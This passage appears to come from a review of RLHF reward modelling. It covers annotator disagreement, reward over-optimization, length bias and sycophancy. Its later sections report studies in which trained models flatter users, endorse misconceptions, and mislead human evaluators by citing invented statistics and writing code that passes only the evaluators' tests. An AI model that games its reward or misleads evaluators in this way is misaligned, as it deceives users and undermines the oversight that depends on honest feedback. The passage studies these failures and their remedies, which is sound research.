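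A second problem is that, near the ceiling, a drop in accuracy can mean either that a reward model has become worse or that it has become more correct than its annotators. More test pairs don't solve this. Suppose that on 5% of pairs, most annotators choose the wrong answer. A reward model that gives the true answer on those pairs and the modal answer on the rest scores 80.2%. That is the same score as a model that makes mistakes on 5% of pairs where most annotators are right, and lower than that of a model that copies all the annotators' shared errors.

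Some benchmarks avoid the problem of annotator disagreement by using pairs in which one answer is better for a known reason. RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs. Its reasoning section pairs correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems, so the labels don't depend on anyone's preference. The labels are less certain in the safety section, which compares refusals with compliance, and in the two chat sections, which compare weaker answers with stronger ones.

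Human agreement doesn't limit a model's score on this benchmark, because the labels aren't one random annotator's choices. In October 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best reward model led more than 140 others with 94.1%. The next three models in their comparison were less than one point behind, so the benchmark was also becoming less able to distinguish the best models. Their scores still differed on the harder chat pairs, where the leader scored 85.7% and the runner-up 91.4%.

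RewardBench also shows that noisy training labels reduce accuracy. Models with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60% on the harder chat pairs after training on HH-RLHF, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

Smaller tests with constructed pairs can reveal errors that overall accuracy doesn't show. In OpenAI's summarization work, people edited summaries to improve them. The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which human evaluators preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The reward model had nearly matched human agreement on news summaries, but it was more biased toward longer summaries than people were.

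Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%. But in its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers wrongly said that a candidate needs 250 electors to win a US presidential election. Anthropic hadn't expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Anthropic suggests the mistakes may also have happened because people wrote the misleading answers, while the reward model had trained only on answers from models.

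The MT-Bench paper found a similar weakness in GPT-4. The model misjudged answers to 14 of 20 test questions, including elementary mathematics it could solve by itself, because the answers it was grading misled it. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and used its own solution as a reference, it misjudged 3 of 20.

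## When is disagreement something other than error?

Disagreement is something other than error when both annotators have a good reason for their label, but a split vote doesn't show their reasons. If two annotators give different answers when asked for the capital of France, there are at least six possible explanations, and a developer who investigated further would expect to find different evidence under each.

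| Source of disagreement | In the Paris example | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One annotator clicks the wrong button | The same person corrects the label when asked again |
| Ambiguous item | The user may want a name or some background | People accept both answers if allowed to, and agree once the prompt is clear |
| Loose instructions | One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, the other takes it to mean quick to read | Each person is consistent, and agreement rises when the developer defines the term |
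| Differing values or tastes | One annotator likes detail and the other doesn't | Each person's choice is stable, extends to similar items and survives clearer instructions |
| Differing expertise | One annotator knows enough history to question the date | Experts and non-experts differ as groups, and the gap narrows when everyone has the same facts |
| Preference made up on the spot | Neither annotator had a view on length until asked | The same person's choice changes with the wording, the order of the answers or the day |

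Majority voting helps with careless mistakes, but it can discard minority tastes and expert knowledge. Most preference datasets can't show which kind of disagreement caused a split vote, because they contain only one round of labels on one wording of each item.

### Inferring causes from split votes

Without that evidence, researchers have to guess the causes from the items themselves. *Diverging Preferences* did this for the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common cause, noted in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format was noted in 20% and 32%, and vague prompts in 20% and 22%.

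The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons and agreed only moderately among themselves about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Their list of causes also has no category for annotators' slips. Its error category, at 14% and 24%, covers mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently.

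Ambiguity is easier to detect if annotators can accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can defensibly be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia took its wider form. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers won majority approval.

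That figure doesn't show that people agreed on which answers were acceptable. Participants approved 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons, some of which describe local customs or circumstances, are better evidence that the prompts had several good answers.

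Slips can sometimes be detected too. In HateXplain, the dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts that Muhumuza and colleagues studied, annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Of the test posts on which annotators disagreed, 42.6% split them only between "hateful" and "offensive". On these posts, annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for annotators who chose the same label. Careless reading is therefore an unlikely explanation, though some annotators may have read carefully and clicked the wrong label. The overlap also doesn't show whether annotators had different values or the boundary between the two labels was loosely defined.

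*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them. Rereading was associated with more agreement, and long, looping paths through the text with less. People who skipped part of an answer did not disagree more. Looping may be a sign of low confidence, so reading records could help distinguish hesitation from firm differences of opinion.

### When experts and crowdworkers differ

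Each MultiPref comparison has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, its creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

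Random error could produce similar numbers. Suppose everyone shares the same view but departs from it 18% of the time. Two annotators will sometimes make the same mistake, so when both pairs are unanimous, they would pick opposite winners in about 9% of comparisons, ignoring ties. A stronger test would use every comparison on which the four annotators split two against two. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, a third of those splits would put both experts against both crowdworkers by chance, so a much larger share would show a real difference between the groups.

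Other results in Jha's paper do suggest a systematic difference. All three language models used as judges agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to label noise. If that were the cause, the steadiest judges should have leaned most toward the crowd, but they leaned least. Jha therefore withdrew the explanation, and the cause is unknown.

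Despite the reversals, MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. Reversals in opposite directions mostly cancel when averaged, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain.

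A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the labels are interchangeable for training. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so if the reversals follow some feature of the answers, it will learn a different preference from each group. Jha expects this effect but tested only judges, not reward models.

The two panels of summary raters that Narayanan compared are a more extreme case. The largest judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The standard correction for noisy ratings, which divides each correlation by its ceiling, only changes these to about 0.60 and 0.04, because both panels are reliable. The correction adjusts for random error within a panel, so it can't show that two panels are measuring different things.

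Narayanan found the difference by measuring how much the ratings depended on which system had written the summary. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating. For the crowdworkers it explained about 1%, as expected by chance. A developer comparing systems can run this check on any panel before using its labels, although passing it doesn't prove that the panel is right.

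The gap between the panels could reflect expertise, procedure, or both, since only the experts saw each other's scores and rated again. Separating the two effects would take new ratings, with both groups following the same procedure.

### People who contradict themselves

Comparing groups of annotators makes sense only if their members have fairly stable views. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators don't. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people, asked the same political question months apart, answered almost at random.

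Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to two similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

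Many of these pairs aren't contradictions. The search matched prompts but not replies, so a PRISM pair could contain two different replies, which people can reasonably score differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply. The same problem may affect a later check on 43,933 PRISM pairs, which gave a much higher rate of 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought four of them differed in harmfulness. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of annotators gave ratings more than 15 points apart, and 17% more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

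The clearest contradictions are 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same model's identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, an annotator scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications depend on how the researchers interpreted each exchange.

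Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If this pattern is real, inconsistency pulls the combined labels toward leniency rather than averaging out.

However, this analysis measured inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to how much they varied overall. By this measure, someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones would also look inconsistent. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 majority labels, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some of the effect may therefore come from using a narrower pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave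 open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Is disagreement information?

Makers of language datasets long treated disagreement among annotators as noise. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper about data for RLHF and similar training, describes how this view changed. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement is often legitimate. In 2022, Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences, as opposed to mistakes such as misreading the instructions.

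One example comes from a task that researchers once considered objective. A hundred people read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said it does, 17 said the sentence isn't enough to tell, and one said it contradicts the claim about electronics. The 17 weren't necessarily careless, since a general trend may not hold for every technology.

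Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving such differences is a goal in itself, because models now serve people with many different values. They want dataset makers to recruit annotators who reflect the intended users and to publish every annotator's labels. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one ruling but record dissenting opinions.

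The main objection is that a few labels per item aren't enough to separate legitimate differences from noise. Muhumuza and colleagues favor preserving disagreement but concede that with three labels per post, a two-to-one split may only mean that one annotator misread the post. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that legitimate differences are hard to separate reliably from noise, even when annotators explain their choices.

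Collecting more labels per item isn't enough to show whether disagreement is error. A pool in which everyone has the same view but makes random mistakes 16% of the time will split 84 to 16 on average, and so will a pool in which nobody makes mistakes but 16% of people hold the opposite view. This is true whether three people vote or 3,000, and in both pools two random annotators agree 73% of the time. Having the same people label the item again reveals the difference, because they repeat their own label 73% of the time in the first pool and every time in the second.

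Recording who gave each label can also help, because a real difference in values should show up across many items. Few datasets include enough detail. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to test AI judges and found only one, SummEval, that allowed an item-by-item comparison of what two groups' ratings measured.

Some evidence suggests that removing disagreement makes training data worse. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data. One training set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was selected at random. The model trained on the balanced range predicted held-out comparisons best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement predicted them worst. The table gives the rank correlation between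 each model's scores and experts' ratings of summaries.

| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

People agree most when one summary in a pair is obviously worse, for instance because it is ungrammatical. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a reward model trained only on such pairs risks learning superficial features. They trained a summarizer with each of their reward models, and the one trained with the high-agreement model failed to improve on two of three measures of word overlap with reference summaries.

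The table supports this conclusion only in part. The high-agreement model was weaker on coherence and relevance, which are hard to judge, but it was the best on factual consistency, which isn't superficial. Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality. The poor results with low-agreement data are less surprising, because a pair that divides people evenly carries little information about which summary is better.

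### What a model can learn from disagreement

A model that already gives the most common label can still learn from disagreement how views are distributed and which annotator holds which view.

In theory, an ordinary reward model trained on individual votes learns how those votes are distributed, but the models in *Diverging Preferences* learned this poorly. Training on every label instead of the majority label lowered their average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. However, the models still favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones, so they had mostly become less confident overall. Language models used as judges also pick a winner even when people are divided, which can penalize a model for asking what an ambiguous prompt means.

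Another approach is to predict both a mean reward and a variance for each answer, as some of the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues do. With means r₁ and r₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

A near-even vote can mean either that the answers are about equally good or that people's opinions of them vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* trained reward models that predict distributions and tested whether they could identify divided pairs. Their probability of ranking a random divided pair as more contested than a random agreed one was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

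Comparisons alone can't fully determine the means and variances. If two answers have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the formula predicts that 76% of people prefer the better one. Doubling all the means and standard deviations gives the same 76%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had the same problem. It found that when an annotator preferred an answer more strongly, another annotator was more likely to agree, but its data couldn't show whether the cause was a larger gap in quality or less noise.

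*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra labels per answer solve this problem. One records whether the answer passes a low quality standard, and the other whether it passes a high one. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 fit both probabilities.

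Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. An ordinary model was 71.7% accurate, and one that predicted variance without the extra labels reached 73.2%. With the extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, however, one of the models with extra labels scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, penalizing answers with high variance improved the results, as judged by a separate reward model.

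These gains may come from additional supervision rather than a better account of human disagreement. Fang and colleagues trained their models on extra labels, from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, that the ordinary model did not get. The predicted variance also depends partly on those AI labels. People could supply similar labels instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) had six experts grade the quality of role-play answers. It removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences in degree, as when two annotators prefer the same answer but one grades the rejected answer "normal" and the other grades it "bad".

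Variance in the labels doesn't show who holds which view. Standard training pools everyone's labels anonymously, but a model that is given the annotator's identity can learn individual preferences. In jury learning, developers use such predictions to choose whose views count. Abercrombie and colleagues had crowdworkers label the same items twice and found that they matched their own earlier labels more often than each other's, so knowing the annotator should help at least a little. Knowing the annotator could also help a policy learn to tell that person what they want to hear.

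Learning individual preferences takes many labels per person, and the preferences have to be stable. Muhumuza and colleagues' model had separate outputs only for the 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts. Even thousands of labels wouldn't reveal what someone thinks of a reply to "Hello" if they score the same reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for stability by repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items. In their example, five people give 10,000 ratings for $5,000, and the repeats add 500 ratings and $250.

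## What does further optimization reward?

Optimization can make a policy favor an answer much more strongly than annotators do. In the Paris example, 70% of annotators prefer the longer answer. A reward model fitted to their votes stops changing once it scores that answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because that gap correctly predicts the 70%. But training a policy against this reward keeps making the longer answer more likely, even beyond 70%, because that answer always scores higher.

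The main restraint is usually a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If t is the strength of optimization relative to that penalty, the best policy has

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(t × reward).

Suppose the starting model writes the longer answer half the time. At t = 1, the trained policy writes it 70% of the time, as often as annotators would choose it. At t = 2 the rate is 84%, and at t = 5 it is 99%. If annotators' preference is only 55 to 45, a similar rate takes more optimization, reaching 98% at t = 20.

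Random labeling errors mostly weaken this process, since they shrink reward differences but keep their order. Halving every reward affects the policy exactly as halving t would, so a developer can make up for weaker rewards by optimizing harder. In *Aligning to Illusions*, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal halved. This fits the formula for random flips, in which flipping 25% of the labels halves a small reward difference.

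Errors that annotators share become part of the reward. If annotators overrate confident answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and further optimization then makes the policy more confident.

Random error can have a similar effect when data are scarce, because a reward model that has learned chance mistakes repeats them whenever it scores an answer.

### Quality and appearance

A small model shows how much harm a shared error does. Suppose annotators judge answers by

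reward = quality + 0.5 × appearance,

and the reward model has learned this rule perfectly. Appearance stands for anything annotators like that doesn't make an answer better, such as a confident tone. Among the policy's answers, quality and appearance are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution.

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimize, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The reward has a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, so the winning answer's reward averages 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in reward, and with normal distributions it accounts for the same share of the winner's reward. The winner's quality is therefore 2.24 above average. The other 0.56 of its reward comes from appearance, which is 1.12 above average.

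Choosing by quality alone would have gained 2.51, so the shared error reduces the gain by only about a tenth. Quality also keeps rising as n grows.

That changes if each unit of appearance lowers true quality by c units, perhaps because padding crowds out content, and annotators don't notice. The gain from the best of 100 is then 2.24 × (1 − c/2). It halves at c = 1, disappears at c = 2, and becomes a loss of 1.12 at c = 3. When c is fixed, quality either rises or falls from the start.

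Quality can also rise at first and fall later, if the harm from appearance grows faster than appearance does. Length may work this way, since answers that are much too long or much too short are worse. The last column of the table subtracts the square of appearance from quality, while the reward model still adds 0.5 per unit of appearance.

| Answers sampled | Gain in appearance | Gain in quality, no cost | Gain in quality, cost of 3 per unit | Gain in quality, squared cost |
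|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.38 | −0.69 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.24 | −1.12 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.90 | −1.45 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 3.45 | −1.72 | 0.66 |

Quality can stop improving if appearance has heavy tails, even when better appearance does not reduce it. Heavy tails mean that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the original model, an answer with reward r has an expected quality of 0.8r, so expected quality rises with reward. If appearance instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, expected quality is only about 4/r for large r. About one answer in 7,000 then scores above 10. An answer with a reward of exactly 10 has an expected quality of 0.4 instead of 8, because almost all of its reward comes from an extreme value of appearance.

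In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true utility, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

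### Over-optimization without human error

The standard measurement of this effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

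The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). The best-of-n curve has the same form as the squared-cost example, with a gain roughly proportional to d and a loss roughly proportional to d². Gao and colleagues chose this form using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

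Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data had no effect. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It stopped the policy at a smaller KL divergence without raising the gold score at any given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

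The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from the small reward models' failure to copy the gold model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They note that their setup leaves out a second problem, the difference between what labelers choose and what they actually want. If the gold model overrated long answers, the experiment would have counted longer answers as an improvement.

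Collecting new labels during training addresses only the first problem. New comparisons correct the reward model on the policy's current answers. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. But if annotators share an error, the new labels will contain it too.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of data to the theory. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, it proves that the expected gain is at most

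σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting the policy move further helps only until K reaches about ln(pM), so the safe distance grows very slowly with data. If p is close to one, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

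In the paper's experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, ln M fit almost equally well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992 for √(ln M)), so the data mainly rule out faster growth.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Win rates followed the same curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning.

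### Length and style

Length is the best-known aspect of appearance that training on human labels rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and that controlling for length substantially changes how models rank in crowdsourced votes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from *A Long Way to Go* (2023) in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long, lower-quality answers. Gao and colleagues also saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

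A preference for longer answers can be reasonable because, among ordinary answers, the informative ones tend to be longer. Length stops being a reasonable clue to quality when a policy can make answers longer without adding information.

Subtracting points for length leaves other biases in place and can strengthen their influence. Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 times length plus 0.5 times confidence, all independent standard normals. On average, the highest-reward answer of 100 gains 2.05 in quality and 1.02 in each of the other two. With length removed from the reward, quality gains 2.24, but confidence also rises, to 1.12. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this shift of optimization from one bias to another. Other biases it lists include overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer and invented supporting details. In the DPO experiments, a length correction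 changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more on length.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is a particularly clear case because sycophantic answers can often be checked against a true label.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 rated each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a logistic regression predicted the annotators' choices from those ratings. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the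 strongest predictors of being chosen, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can greatly amplify a small preference. If answers with some feature win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons and nothing opposes that preference, a policy that initially showed the feature in half of its answers will show it in 92% of them at t = 10.

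Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, on 266 common misconceptions, pairing answers that endorsed each misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because each was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The test is therefore better evidence of what strong optimization might find than of how the reward model scores typical answers.

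Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured, but during reinforcement learning the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how both can happen. They prove that training makes a behavior more common on a prompt exactly when the behavior has a positive covariance with e^(t × reward) among the starting model's answers. With weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, optimization has little to amplify.

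To test this, they wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew, but reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more honest about some mistakes and less honest about others.

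Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. The base models already shifted toward answers suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

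The pattern was different when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. This increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Preference optimization then made the Tülu-3 models give in less often and OLMo-2 more often. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

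Released models also show that the effect depends on the training recipe. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), sycophancy fell about tenfold from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same base weights but different later training. It rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral trained with DPO.

### Human approval without correctness

In the sycophancy tests, optimization exploited the reward model's choices. Wen and colleagues asked whether optimization also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then hired people to judge 250 outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

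For the reading task, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and another on human judgments of similar answers. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
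|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and in the first row it fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers is worse than guessing. Evaluators used all their time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model cited invented statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

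The programming reward also shows that human-level agreement guarantees little. The reward used two easy tests, and its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59. That was almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators, and higher than the 0.49 correlation between true correctness and evaluators' judgments.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model answered correctly more often and misled people much less often. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

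However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The human judgments are still evidence that people can approve wrong outputs more often as models change, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this change.

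*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides less direct evidence for the pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the starting model. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and true but misleading statements by 4.1%. These four figures measure style, so they don't show how many people came to believe something false.

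### Remedies

Some remedies target the reward model's own errors. Yan and colleagues use a reward model that outputs several estimates of the reward, and train the policy on a weighted mix of the most confident estimate and the worst case. They report better benchmark results and more stable long training runs. Their method discourages answers on which the estimates differ, but it is unlikely to help with errors the estimates share, and they will tend to share errors because they all come from the same labels.

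Cleaning the data can remove mistakes that stand out. Yeh and colleagues cleaned HH-RLHF automatically and trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged this model's answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This evaluation can't reveal biases that GPT-4 shares with the cleaning method.

Correcting an error that annotators share requires information that their votes don't contain. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* modifies the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well an annotator is likely to judge each comparison, and the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy. This method still requires knowing where annotators are unreliable.

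Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false claim. They prove that the right penalty gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF, in KL divergence, among those that don't become more sycophantic than the starting model. For each prompt it is

penalty = max(0, (1/t) × ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(t × reward) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty is zero where optimization would already favor correction. They did not test it by training a policy. In practice, it also needs a reliable way to recognize both agreement and false claims, and a policy could learn to exploit mistakes in that detector.

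Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Choosing answers by the resulting scores led to less sycophancy. Training directly against sycophancy can also help. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, it reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model.

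### Why preference training still improves models

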